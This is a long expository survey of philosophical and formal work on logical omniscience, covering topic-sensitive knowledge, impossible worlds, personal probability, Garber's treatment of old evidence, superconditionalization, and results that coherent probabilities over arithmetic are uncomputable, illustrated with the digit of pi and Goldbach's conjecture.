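An agent who knows something seems to know some of its consequences automatically, however little she can compute. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) ask which consequences these are. The problem applies to any agent and concerns only what it means to know something, not how quick or forgetful the agent is or what she ought to have worked out.

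People don't know everything that follows from what they know, but nobody can know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that Jones is late. These models are meant to account for both facts. An inference can't explain why anyone who knows that Jones is horrendously late also knows that he is late, since an agent might fail to make the inference. Instead, his being late is part of his being horrendously late, so an agent who knows the whole already knows the part.

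A list of sentences can contain "Jones is horrendously late" without "Jones is late". One could ban such lists, but Hawke and colleagues think that any ban would either be ad hoc or contradict the idea that what we know is as finely divided as sentences. They have a similar complaint about explicit knowledge in awareness models and impossible worlds where any set of sentences may be true.

Their own account gives a sentence two kinds of content, the set of possible worlds where it is true and a topic. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are true at the same worlds but are about different things. A sentence has the same topic as its negation, and the topic of "$A$ and $B$" combines the topics of $A$ and $B$. The account also divides a person's knowledge among several frames of mind, much like the fragments that Stalnaker and Lewis proposed. Each frame $i$ has its own set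 of worlds and its own topic, and

$$K_i\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \varphi \text{ is true at every world of } i \text{ and the topic of } \varphi \text{ is part of the topic of } i$$

The agent knows a sentence if she knows it in at least one frame.

This gives the right answer about Jones if we treat "horrendously late" as entailing "late" and its topic as including the topic of "late". It also explains Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who may have known that England could avoid war with France. This implies that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but he didn't know that because he had no concept of nuclear weapons. Similarly, someone who knows $A$ need not know "$A$ or $B$", because $B$ may introduce a topic she has never considered.

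Hawke and colleagues also question whether an agent can always extend her knowledge by drawing consequences. Suppose Mary has checked her tax return carefully and knows that it contains no mistake. In another frame of mind, she knows that if the return contains no mistake, any report of one is wrong, and she knows that her very reliable accountant has reported one. His report is in fact wrong. When Mary puts all this together, she reasonably begins to doubt her own checking. She doesn't come to know that the accountant is wrong, and she no longer knows that the return is correct. An agent who can draw a conclusion from what she knows may therefore do better to give up a premise.

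Topics help much less with the digit of pi. Anyone who understands $D$ knows that the digit is a 7 or is not. The sentence "$D$ or not $D$" has the same topic as both $D$ and "not $D$", and whichever of these two is true is true at every possible world. By the condition above, anyone who knows that the digit is a 7 or is not therefore knows whether it is a 7.

Hawke and colleagues point out this consequence themselves, using Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true and a priori, then on their account everyone who knows that it is either true or false knows that it is true. They agree that this is implausible and that Stalnaker's appeal to ignorance about words doesn't fully remove the difficulty. They leave open whether to repair the account by defining more strictly when one content is part of another, or by admitting what they acknowledge would be mathematically impossible situations,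 in which the conjecture is false.

A more recent paper on the same lines, *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo 2026), defines ignorance directly rather than in terms of knowledge. On its definition, an agent is ignorant whether $\varphi$ if she doesn't grasp the topic of $\varphi$, or if $\varphi$ is true at some open world and false at another. Someone who lacks the concepts can therefore be ignorant of a theorem. But by a rule of the system, an agent who grasps a theorem's topic is not ignorant whether it is true. If the axioms of PA are part of the logic, a bettor who understands the question about pi still can't be ignorant of the answer.

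Their discussion does draw a useful distinction between not knowing a claim and being ignorant about it. Someone who knows that 1 + 1 is not 3 doesn't know that 1 + 1 = 3, but several philosophers deny that this is ignorance. Similarly, our agent knows neither "2 + 2 = 5" nor $D$, but she is ignorant only about $D$, since she knows the negation of "2 + 2 = 5" but not the negation of $D$.

### Where the contents come from

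The main objection to the syntactic approach is that a list of the sentences someone knows can be complete and correct without explaining how or why she knows them. The list in the table contains "2 + 2 ≠ 5" and leaves out the digit of pi, but the approach would equally have allowed the modeller to do the reverse. Halpern and Pucella raise the same issue for all four approaches, arguing that a modeller has to explain where the list, the awareness set, the procedure or the impossible worlds come from.

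Algorithmic knowledge gives the most direct answer. The procedure in the table reaches "2 + 2 ≠ 5" by calculating, and it fails to reach the digit because the calculation is too long. It would treat other sums the same way, including ones the modeller never considered. A list can also be explanatory, but only as the output of a procedure that generates it. Kurt Konolige's 1986 model, for example, starts from a fixed set of sentences and adds whatever an incomplete set of inference rules yields.

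A procedure can also explain why the form of a question matters. In Stalnaker's example, most people can easily confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would find it much harder to name the prime factors of 1591, even though the two answers contain the same information. Confirming the product takes one multiplication, while someone who tries the primes in order has eleven failed divisions before reaching 37. If she can carry out only a few of these steps, she can answer only the first question.

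Computer scientists use algorithmic knowledge to study security. In a standard model by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, an adversary intercepts messages. He can take messages apart and put them together, but he can decrypt them only if he has the key. A procedure searches through combinations of these operations to determine which messages he can extract from those he has intercepted.

An algorithm explains nothing unless it resembles the way the agent actually reasons. The procedure in the equivalence proof just returns "Yes" for a chosen set of sentences, so it amounts to a list of those sentences. Modellers often don't know how the agent reasons, and sometimes they don't need to. Halpern and Pucella imagine Alice wondering whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has managed to read a message. If Alice has no idea what method Eve uses, she can use an awareness model in which Eve is aware of the message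 in some worlds but not in others, and assign probabilities to those worlds.

Algorithmic knowledge also gives the bettor only a "?". Representing a credence of one in ten requires something like the ten-world model, so it would also help to explain where impossible worlds come from.

Hintikka treated a sentence with quantifiers ("every", "some") as a game in which two players draw individuals from an urn. "Everyone has a parent" takes two draws, because one player draws a person and the other then has to draw that person's parent. The contents of the urn stay the same throughout the game at a possible world, but may change between draws at Hintikka's impossible worlds. In an example from Jago, the urn contains two individuals, $a$ and $b$, for the first and second draws, but only $a$ for the third. This change doesn't affect the truth of any sentence that takes at most two draws, so a person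 who thinks only two draws ahead will mistake the world for a possible one.

Jago argues that this ingenious approach doesn't solve the problem. One reason to doubt the approach is that the number of draws is a poor measure of difficulty. An equation with a billion numbers added up on each side contains no quantifiers and so takes no draws, but nobody could check it by hand.

The proposal that Halpern and Pucella sketch themselves is more promising. They observe that people describe the possibilities they consider by some condition, rather than constructing them one at a time, and then discard the ones that are clearly impossible. Suppose that an agent cares whether each of $k$ numbers is prime. There are $2^k$ combinations of answers, and only one is possible. With a simple test, she might learn that 3 is prime, but not whether $2^{24036583} - 1$ is. She keeps the worlds consistent with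 the results, and rules out more of them if she puts more work into the test. She can consider a world where a composite number is prime because her description of it leaves out the details of multiplication.

The arithmetic example begins with twenty descriptions, which combine the two possible truth values of "2 + 2 = 5" with the ten possible values of the digit. A test that may use the axioms 1,000 times discards the ten descriptions on which 2 + 2 = 5 but can't discard any others. The remaining ten are the worlds of the earlier model, but now there is a reason for each exclusion. A test without limits would discard all but one description and make the agent omniscient about the digit.

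So impossible worlds can answer the objection, but only with the help of an algorithm. *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (Solaki 2017) similarly combines the two by making each inference a step that uses up the agent's resources. Deciding how strict the test should be is harder, because Bjerring has proved an impossibility result about attempts to exclude all the obviously impossible worlds and keep the rest.

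The test also does not determine how probable the remaining worlds are. If ten remain, a model may assign a credence of 0.1 to each, or 0.91 to one and 0.01 to each of the other nine. Both sets of credences add up to 1 and give 0 to "2 + 2 = 5".

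## Probability relative to what the agent has not yet ruled out

A test that rules out some descriptions of arithmetic leaves an agent with a set of open worlds, but it does little to determine what her credences should be. Hacking gave a partial answer in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), his reply to Savage's puzzle about pi. He proposed keeping the laws of probability but replacing "logically possible" in them with "possible as far as this agent can tell". He called such possibilities personal because they differ between agents and become fewer as an agent learns.

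### Which worlds count in a Dutch book

Under the Dutch-book argument, someone is irrational if her bets lose money in every world on a given list. Hacking and Pettigrew list exactly the worlds that she has not yet ruled out by observation, testimony or reasoning. If her bets lose in all of those, she can see the loss from her own point of view. Pettigrew, who has developed Hacking's idea in most detail, also considers other lists. If the list contained only the actual world, anyone who lost a bet would be irrational, which confuses bad luck with bad judgement. If it contained all possible worlds, someone who bet in 1700 that water is not H₂O would be irrational. The bettor could not see the loss coming in either case.

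De Finetti's theorem holds for any such list. Pettigrew therefore requires an agent's credences to be a weighted average of the truth values at her own open worlds, and calls this requirement Personal Probabilism.

The woman who gives each possible value of the $10^{100}$th digit of pi a credence of 0.1 has ten open worlds, and her ticket on a 7 pays out in one of them. So on Hacking's reading she is not irrational, even if the digit is not a 7. The man with a credence of 0.2 in each digit is still irrational, because his bets lose money in all ten worlds. Someone who has followed the refutation of "2 + 2 = 5" has no open world in which the equation is true, so she must give it a credence of 0.

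These verdicts are sensible and don't depend on how far anyone is from omniscience. But Personal Probabilism puts no limits on how the woman weights her open worlds, so it also lets her strongly favour one digit for no reason.

Pettigrew shows with a small example how the ordinary laws return as an agent learns. She has credences in three sentences, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and $C$ is in fact the sentence "$A$ or $B$". If she has not noticed how $C$ is built, all eight combinations of truth values are open to her and she may have any credences she likes, including a lower credence in $C$ than in $A$. Once she notices, four combinations remain, and her credences must satisfy

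$$\Pr(A) \leq \Pr(C), \qquad \Pr(B) \leq \Pr(C), \qquad \Pr(C) \leq \Pr(A) + \Pr(B)$$

If she then learns that $A$ and $B$ are incompatible, three combinations remain, and $\Pr(C)$ must equal $\Pr(A) + \Pr(B)$, which is the usual addition law.

### Old evidence and new derivations

Scientists sometimes change their minds about a theory because of a piece of logic. By 1915, astronomers had known for more than half a century that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun moves round slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein then showed that general relativity predicts the observed motion, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayesian theory has trouble explaining why. Let $H$ be Einstein's theory and $E$ the fact about Mercury. Everyone already knew $E$, so its credence was 1, and

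$$\Pr(H \mid E) = \frac{\Pr(H \wedge E)}{\Pr(E)} = \Pr(H)$$

Evidence that everyone already has can't raise anyone's credence in anything.

What was new in 1915 was the derivation. In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed to give the agent an additional sentence, "$H$ implies $E$", with a credence of its own. In symbols it is $H \vdash E$. For the purposes of probability theory this sentence is a single unanalysed unit, so the agent need not be certain whether it is true. To connect it with its parts, Garber added a condition, which Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, states as follows:

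$$\Pr(A \wedge (A \vdash B)) = \Pr(A \wedge B \wedge (A \vdash B))$$

The agent thus gives no credence to the case in which $A$ is true and implies $B$, but $B$ is false.

Suppose that a physicist in 1915 is certain of $E$ and has a credence of 0.3 in $H$. She thinks there is an 80% chance that $H$ implies $E$ if $H$ is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. Her credences are then:

| | $H$ implies $E$ | $H$ does not imply $E$ | Total |
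|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ is true | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| $H$ is false | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

When she reads Einstein's derivation, she conditions on "$H$ implies $E$", and her credence in his theory rises to

$$\Pr(H \mid H \vdash E) = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

It has more than doubled without any new observation of Mercury. Pettigrew explains why the agent needs the extra sentence. Without it, we would have to treat the discovery as ruling out the world in which $H$ is true and $E$ is false. But she is certain of $E$, so she already gives that world no credence, and ruling it out would change nothing.

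Her credence rises only because she thought the theory was more likely to have this implication if it was true than if it was false. Jeffrey describes a case in which discovering an implication would lower credence. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light, we would trust the theory less, because it would probably imply this only by being inconsistent and therefore implying everything.

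Jeffrey also asks why anyone should expect a true theory to imply a particular fact. He suspects that Newton did not know the details of the tides when he formulated his theory of gravity, but expected the theory to imply the truth about them, whatever that was. David Lewis helped him turn this into a theorem. Suppose you are sure that $H$ implies some answer to a question, but not sure that it implies the right one. Let $T$ say that it implies the right one. A true theory can't imply a wrong answer, so $\Pr(T \mid H) = 1$, and by Bayes' theorem

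$$\Pr(H \mid T) = \frac{\Pr(H)}{\Pr(T)} > \Pr(H)$$

A theory gains no support in this way if somebody built the known answer into it, because she was sure of $T$ from the start. John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore extended the result to theories that nobody expected to bear on the question. Such a theory still gains support from implying the right answer, unless it would lose credibility by implying any answer at all, as the theory of acupuncture would.

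Garber's device also works for pi. Let $A$ be the axioms needed to compute its digits, and suppose the bettor is certain of $A$. If her credence in "$A$ implies that the digit is a 7" is 0.1, Garber's condition requires her credence that the digit is a 7 to be at least 0.1. But the condition does not determine how confident she should be of the implication. It would allow her a credence of only 0.5 in "$A$ implies that 2 + 2 is not 5", although she could check this in a minute.

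Garber's agent also keeps much of her logical omniscience, because she is certain of every tautology she can build from her sentences with "and", "or" and "not". The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that some of these are far too complex for anyone to recognise. Even in a simpler case like Peirce's Law, she would be certain before drawing up a truth table.

### A credence that rises row by row

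Pettigrew's theory can describe the logic student who does need the truth table. Each of the four rows in the final column will show "true" or "false", so there are 16 possible patterns, and at first she can't rule out any of them. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that the formula is true in every row, because teachers often set such exercises. She spreads the other 50% evenly over the other 15 patterns, which gives each a probability of 1/30.

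The formula is $((p \to q) \to p) \to p$, and a conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. In the two rows where $p$ is true, the formula's second part is true, so the formula is true. In the two rows where $p$ is false, $p \to q$ is true, so $(p \to q) \to p$ is false and the formula is again true. Each completed row rules out half of the remaining patterns. After one row, the all-true pattern has a weight of 15/30 and the seven other remaining patterns have a combined weight of 7/30, so her credence that the formula is always true is 15/22, or about 0.68.

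| Rows completed | Patterns still open | Credence that the formula is always true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Personal Probabilism finds no fault with her at any stage, and it demands certainty only when she has finished.

The student conditions on the result for each row, and she had a credence in that result beforehand. People also learn things for which they had no sentence. In an example of Pettigrew's, an agent has credences of 1/4 in $A$, 2/3 in $B$ and 3/4 in "$A$ or $B$", but has never considered "$A$ and $B$". She then rules out the world in which both are true. She can't condition on a sentence that she has no credence in, but her three credences fit only one set of weights for her four open worlds. She drops one world and scales up the rest:

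| Open world | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ are both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only $A$ is true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only $B$ is true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither is true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

Her new credences are 1/10 in $A$, 6/10 in $B$ and 7/10 in "$A$ or $B$". This way of updating is called superconditionalization. Pettigrew proves that an agent who plans to update in any other way would accept bets, some before she learns and some after, that together lose money in every world compatible with what she learns.

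The original problem may return, because the rule now requires an agent to be certain of whatever is true in all her open worlds, and she might not have noticed that it is. Pettigrew replies that she can't rule out every world in which a sentence is false without realising it. But it seems that she can. A detective who clears the cook on Monday and the gardener on Tuesday may fail to notice that only the butler remains. Pettigrew could say that the detective has not really ruled out the other possibilities until he puts the two results together. But then ruling something out seems much the same as being certain that it is false, and it is hard to see how anyone could break the rule.

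### Whether the rule forbids anything

Hacking deliberately put no logical conditions on what an agent may leave open. He thought that even a modest condition would "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge". Without any, an agent may leave open even the most blatant contradiction. Hacking hoped that the bets of a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent would still keep the agent coherent. Eells answered that such a bookmaker can't exploit an incoherence neither of them has noticed, so the agent counts as rational as long as she doesn't notice it.

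Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, makes a stronger objection to a similar view held by the philosopher Robbie Williams. On Williams's view, a world is open to a person if, as far as she is concerned, it might be the actual one, and a rational person is certain of whatever is true in every world open to her. Dogramaci argues that nobody could violate this requirement. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow, 0.5 in snow, and 0.75 in "rain or snow". She would be breaking the addition law if she thought it could not both rain and snow. But one can always say that she leaves open that it will do both. Dogramaci thinks this is always the better interpretation, since it has no drawbacks and avoids calling her irrational. One can excuse a student in the same way if he is certain that he is thinking, has followed Descartes's argument, and still doubts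 that he exists.

Pettigrew replies that ruling out a world and setting a credence are separate processes, so one can happen without the other. For example, he has often proved that "if $p$ then $q$" implies "if not $q$ then not $p$", so he would violate Personal Probabilism if some malfunction left him with a credence of 0.5 in this. His reply is fair if what a person has ruled out depends on more than how confident she is, but the case of the detective suggests that what she has ruled out may be hard to determine.

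A better reply concerns changes of credence. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, imagine that the person with the odd weather forecast learns that it is snowing and then lowers her credence in "rain or snow" to 0.25. Beforehand, the worlds with snow had a total weight of 0.5, and the worlds in which "rain or snow" is false had 0.25. So at least half of the weight on snow was on worlds in which "rain or snow" is true, and her new credence must be at least 0.5. To excuse her, one would have to revise her initial credences. One could probably do this often enough, but it is a strange way to find out what somebody believes.

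Williams suggested to Dogramaci, as another way out, that what is open to a person might depend on which logic she accepts, whatever she says at the moment. This would give the rule some force, but someone who accepted classical logic and was confident of the axioms of PA would again have to be confident of every theorem.

### Which conclusions an agent ought to draw

Dogramaci's own proposal ties the rules to what a person is in a position to know, and states them as rules for reasoning. He calls such rules dynamic, because they tell a person how to revise her credences and on what basis, whereas coherence only describes how her credences should fit together at one time. Three of them are roughly these:

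- If you are considering $p$ along with evidence that lets you know $p$, become certain of $p$ on the basis of that evidence.
- If you are considering $p$ and $q$, and can know that $p$ is not true without $q$, make sure that you are at least as confident of $q$ as of $p$.
- If you are considering several statements and can know that exactly one is true, adjust your credences so that they add up to 1.

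A person can know what follows from her knowledge by a simple step, but she needs a proof to know a remote consequence. The rules therefore require the bettor to reject "2 + 2 = 5" and to have credences that add up to 1 across the ten digits, but not to be certain of any digit.

Dogramaci includes the word "considering" because he accepts the philosopher Gilbert Harman's advice not to clutter one's mind with trivial consequences. He uses this advice to answer an argument by David Christensen. In Christensen's example, Kelly knows that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, but she does not conclude that she is in danger. She is clearly irrational, and Christensen takes omniscience to be what we get if we eliminate every mistake of this kind. Dogramaci replies that Kelly must draw the conclusion because she ought to care whether she is in danger, but that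 she has no such reason to care about most theorems.

Pettigrew criticises people who don't think hard enough by asking what thinking would be worth to them. He uses I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent who updates properly never expects free information to make her decisions worse, and expects it to improve them if it might change her mind. Thinking isn't free, but she ought to do it if the expected gain outweighs the time and effort.

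Suppose someone offers the logic student a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the formula is always true. If she decides before starting her truth table, her credence is 0.5, so she refuses and gains nothing. If she completes the table first, there is a 50% chance that she will buy the ticket and make 40 cents, so the table is worth 20 cents to her. She ought to complete it unless she values her time and effort at more than that. Similarly, knowing the $10^{100}$th digit of pi would be worth 9 cents to a woman who could pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7. Computing the digit would cost far more than 9 cents, so the theory does not require her to try, which answers Savage's complaint.

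This approach has an advantage over Dogramaci's because it needs no boundary between simple and remote consequences. It also allows a higher standard for a logic teacher than for her student, because the same proof takes the teacher less effort. And it gives Pettigrew a reason to require logical but not empirical omniscience of an ideal agent. If such an agent can compute without effort, she should do all the computing, but she still has to look at a coin to learn how it landed. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on defining an ideal agent as one who computes without effort but needs effort to gather evidence.

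### Credences after a limited number of steps

In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring add a model of how an agent comes to draw a conclusion. Her open worlds can be arbitrarily illogical, so "It is raining" may be true at a world where "It is raining or snowing" is not. They don't require worlds to respect even obvious consequences, because that would bring back logical omniscience. Instead, they model her logical competence by how she can change these worlds through reasoning.

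They say that $A$ $n$-entails $B$ if the agent can get from $A$ to $B$ with at most $n$ uses of her rules of inference. When she reasons for $n$ steps, each impossible world in her set gives way to one that contains the same sentences and possibly others that she can infer from them in that many steps. The new world inherits the old one's probability. Skipper and Bjerring prove that if $A$ $n$-entails $B$ and her credence in $A$ is $x$, then

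$$\text{after some reasoning of at most } n \text{ steps,} \quad \Pr(B) \geq x$$

For example, if she is 70% confident that it is raining, she may start with no confidence in "It is raining or snowing", but one step of reasoning can raise her confidence to at least 70%. She can also become certain of any tautology that has a proof of at most $n$ steps. A standard Bayesian agent would satisfy both conditions before doing any reasoning.

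If the axioms of PA are true at all of the agent's open worlds, a modest number of reasoning steps will make her certain that 2 + 2 is not 5, while no realistic number will settle the $10^{100}$th digit of pi. This is the right result, but reasoning in this model only adds sentences to worlds, so it can raise a credence but never lower one. If the agent began with a credence of 0.3 in "2 + 2 = 5", she would still have that credence after proving that 2 + 2 is not 5, and 30% of the probability would be on worlds that contain both sentences. One could fix this by discarding worlds that contain an explicit contradiction and scaling up the probabilities of the rest, as in superconditionalization.

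Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that the model tells us what an agent can infer but not what she should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that an agent who drew every conclusion within her reach would fill her mind with trivialities. They add that formal epistemology doesn't tell people which evidence to collect either. Pettigrew regards Skipper and Bjerring's work as complementary to his. They describe how an agent arrives at a logical truth, and he says when doing so is worth the effort and how she should then revise her credences.

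### Updating on a mistake

Anyone who does long calculations will sometimes get one wrong and rule out the actual world. Staffel and De Bona give the example of Bob, who wants to hang a swing and calculates whether the tree is strong enough. The calculation is well within his abilities, but he makes an error and concludes that the swing is safe when it isn't.

It is not obvious how Bob should revise his other credences. Pettigrew's betting argument considers only the losses at worlds that are still open after the update, and in Bob's case the actual world is no longer among them. Staffel and De Bona show with an example why this matters. Applied to Bob, let $E$ say that the tree is strong enough and $X$ that the swing will last ten years. His credence is 0.8 in $E$ and 0.4 in $E$ and $X$ together. If he becomes certain of $E$, his credence in $X$ should therefore be $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. Suppose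 he plans to make it 0.4 instead. A bookmaker can then offer him three bets that he will consider fair:

- He pays 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if $E$ and $X$ are both true.
- He pays 8 cents for a ticket that pays 40 cents if $E$ is false.
- Once he is certain of $E$, he sells the bookmaker a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if $X$ is true.

If $E$ is true, Bob loses 8 cents whatever happens to the swing. But if $E$ and $X$ are both false, he gains 32 cents, so his bad plan doesn't lose money in every world that was open to him at the start. Michael Rescorla's remedy is to call off the last bet if $E$ is false, so that Bob loses 8 cents in every case.

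Staffel and De Bona give a general argument of this kind for agents with personal possibilities. It starts from the principle that an agent's present credences should be a weighted average of the credences she might have later. If she violates it, she is open to a loss at every world she began with, including those she later rules out, and some alternative credences are more accurate than hers at all those worlds. They prove that an agent who satisfies the principle, and whose new credences fit with being certain of what she takes herself to have learned, updates by superconditionalization. This holds whether she has learned a truth or become certain of a falsehood, and whether the matter is empirical or mathematical.

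So Bob should update on his wrong answer and hang the swing, which sounds far too lenient. Staffel and De Bona discuss five responses and consider three of them tenable. One is to accept the verdict, on the grounds that Bob is no worse than a man whose tree expert mixes up two species and gives him bad advice. Another is to add separate rules about which conclusions people may reason from. For example, a man who believes he is the pope should infer that he is a Catholic, but that doesn't make his belief that he is the pope rational. A third is to reject personal possibilities altogether and treat probability theory as an account of what the evidence supports, whether or not anyone has worked it out.

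Adding separate rules seems the most reasonable response, because standard Bayesian theory also needs them to explain what is wrong with becoming certain of a piece of evidence by a lucky guess. In Bob's case, Pettigrew's comparison of benefits and drawbacks could supply the rule. Checking the calculation would take a few minutes, and his children's safety depends on the result. But he has to apply the rule before he becomes certain of the answer, because after that he will expect to gain nothing by checking.

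## Coherent probabilities over all of arithmetic

Personal Probabilism lets an agent weight the worlds she has not ruled out however she likes. A more ambitious project in logic is to find one coherent probability function that covers every sentence of arithmetic, so that anybody could in principle look up the probability of Goldbach's conjecture. Such a function would describe a logically omniscient agent, so people could not follow it in practice. No program can compute such a function even with unlimited time, so giving an agent more time to compute would not make her omniscient.

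The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of inductive reasoning whose language is rich enough for all of empirical science and whose probabilities are accessible enough for the theory to serve as the design of a "learning machine". Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that these two aims conflict once the language contains arithmetic.

### The Gaifman condition

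The logician Haim Gaifman worked out in 1964 how to assign probabilities to sentences with quantifiers. In 1982 he and Marc Snir developed the theory for languages that contain arithmetic along with some empirical vocabulary, such as "toss number $n$ lands heads". The numbers are the same in all of their models, and only the empirical facts vary. A probability function in their sense gives 1 to every sentence that is true in all the models, and it adds the probabilities of sentences that exclude each other. It also obeys a rule now known as the Gaifman condition:

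$$\Pr(\exists x\,\psi(x)) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \Pr(\psi(0) \vee \psi(1) \vee \dots \vee \psi(n))$$

The probability that some number has a property is the limit, as $n$ grows, of the probability that at least one number up to $n$ has it. For example, a fair coin has a probability of $1 - 1/2^n$ of landing heads at least once in $n$ tosses, so the probability that it ever lands heads is 1. This condition seems harmless because every natural number has a name in the language, so only a named number could make the existence claim true. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition follows from the other two requirements if the models contain only the named numbers.

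But the condition forces the function to assign Goldbach's conjecture probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Let $C(n)$ be the claim that the even number $2n + 4$ is not the sum of two primes. PA can prove or refute each claim, because there are only finitely many sums to check. If the conjecture is true, PA refutes $C(0)$, $C(1)$ and all the rest, so each has probability 0, and so does any finite disjunction of them. By the Gaifman condition, the probability that there is a counterexample is then 0, so the conjecture has probability 1, even if PA can't prove it. If the conjecture is false, PA proves some $C(n)$, so the conjecture has probability 0.

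The same argument works for more complicated sentences. The twin prime conjecture says that for every $n$ there is a prime $p$ above $n$ such that $p + 2$ is also prime. For any particular $n$, the claim that such a pair exists above $n$ has the same form as the claim that Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample, so its probability is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Applying the Gaifman condition again gives the same result for the whole conjecture. Mercier and colleagues prove by induction on the number of quantifiers that any function that is coherent over PA and obeys the Gaifman condition assigns 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every arithmetical falsehood.

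This makes the function impossible to compute. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. One can number all the sentences, so that formulas about numbers also describe sentences. If some formula $T$ held of exactly the numbers of the true sentences, one could construct a sentence that is true if and only if $T$ does not hold of its number. This sentence would be true if and only if it was not true. A formula that defined the probability function would give such a $T$, namely "has probability 1". Some formula of arithmetic defines the output of any given program, so no program computes the function. Even a machine that could look up whether any given program halts could not compute it.

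Gaifman and Snir knew this and suggested that it is enough to define the function's values for simple empirical sentences without quantifiers, such as "toss 50 lands heads and toss 51 lands tails", since these values fix all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that such sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, although arithmetic was included to give probabilities to richer hypotheses. The suggestion may still suit a statistician who wants to learn about coins and takes mathematics for granted, but it does not help anyone who is betting on mathematical claims.

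### Provability in place of truth

The obvious remedy is to drop the Gaifman condition and replace truth with provability. The function must then give 1 to every theorem of PA, and the probability of "A or B" must be the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever PA proves that they can't both be true. This allows some uncertainty, because PA has models with "nonstandard" numbers that come after 0, 1, 2 and so on. If PA doesn't decide Goldbach's conjecture, an agent can be certain that each of 4, 6, 8 and so on is the sum of two primes and still give any probability from 0 to 1 to the claim that every even number above 2 is. "2 + 2 = 5" and the wrong values of the $10^{100}$th digit of pi still get 0, because PA disproves them.

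There is no computable function of this kind either. Suppose that a program could approximate the probability of any sentence to any requested precision. Make a list of all the sentences of arithmetic, and go through it as follows:

1. Approximate the probabilities of the first sentence and of its negation more and more closely until one of them is definitely above 0. This will happen eventually, because the two add up to 1. Keep that sentence or negation.
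2. Let $A$ be the conjunction of everything kept so far, and let $\varphi$ be the next sentence. Since $\Pr(A)$ is above 0 and

$$\Pr(A \wedge \varphi) + \Pr(A \wedge \neg\varphi) = \Pr(A)$$

at least one of the two terms on the left is above 0. Approximate both until one of them is definitely positive, and keep $\varphi$ or its negation accordingly.
3. Repeat the second step forever.

PA never refutes the conjunction, because anything that PA refutes has probability 0. The sentences kept are therefore consistent with PA, and they include either each sentence of arithmetic or its negation. The program would then have produced a computable, complete and consistent extension of PA. But no such extension exists, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser, implies that every consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can list leaves some sentence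 undecided.

Mercier and colleagues add that no program can even approach such a function from one side, with lower bounds that rise towards each probability or upper bounds that fall towards it. This follows from the result above because the probability of a sentence is 1 minus that of its negation. A program that supplied lower bounds for every sentence would therefore also supply upper bounds, and one could use the two together to compute the function.

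Sentences like Goldbach's conjecture, for which no finite search is sure to give an answer, make a coherent function uncomputable. These results don't explain why nobody can be certain of the $10^{100}$th digit of pi, which is computable but would take too much computation to find.

### A function that a program reaches only in the limit

Some functions that are coherent over PA are limit computable, meaning a program's outputs converge to each probability without showing how close they are. Mercier and colleagues build one by going through a list of sentences and adding each to PA unless the theory so far refutes it, in which case they add its negation. Sentences in the resulting theory get probability 1, and all others get 0. A program can approach this function by treating each sentence as unrefuted until it finds a refutation, and then correcting its output. For any given sentence, it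 makes only finitely many corrections.

The result depends on the order of the list. Suppose that PA can't decide Goldbach's conjecture and that the list begins with its negation. The construction adds the negation, so the function gives probability 1 to the existence of a counterexample, although there is none.

A function whose only values are 0 and 1 also can't learn from evidence. Mercier and colleagues therefore build several such functions from different empirical starting assumptions and take a weighted average. Conditioning on an observation can then change the probabilities, and the average is still limit computable.

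They don't think this meets Putnam's demand for accessible probabilities. One can never tell during the computation how far the current output is from the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. In their words, "a miss here is as good as a mile." They consider the reply that statisticians also rely on methods that are guaranteed to work only in the long run. But good statisticians trust such a method on limited data only if it converges at a reasonable rate, and there is no such guarantee here. Conditional probabilities don't help, since each is a ratio of two probabilities that are themselves only limit computable.

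An idealist can accept all of this, but her ideal agent now has to be more than a computer with unlimited time.

### What computability demands of an agent

Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, uses computability to decide which rules apply to real agents. He is responding in part to the philosopher Jennifer Carr, who argues that theories of limited agents have to choose which limitations excuse a mistake, and that the choice is only a convention. Such theories usually excuse a poor memory, for example, but not delusional reasoning. Lopez-Wild includes only one limitation, that an agent can't do anything a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can't do. He applies it to people, computers and dogs. A requirement that no program can meet, even in principle, therefore doesn't apply to any real agent.

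By this standard, nobody is required to have coherent credences over all of PA. But it doesn't excuse the bettor's ignorance of the $10^{100}$th digit of pi, because it ignores limits of time and memory.

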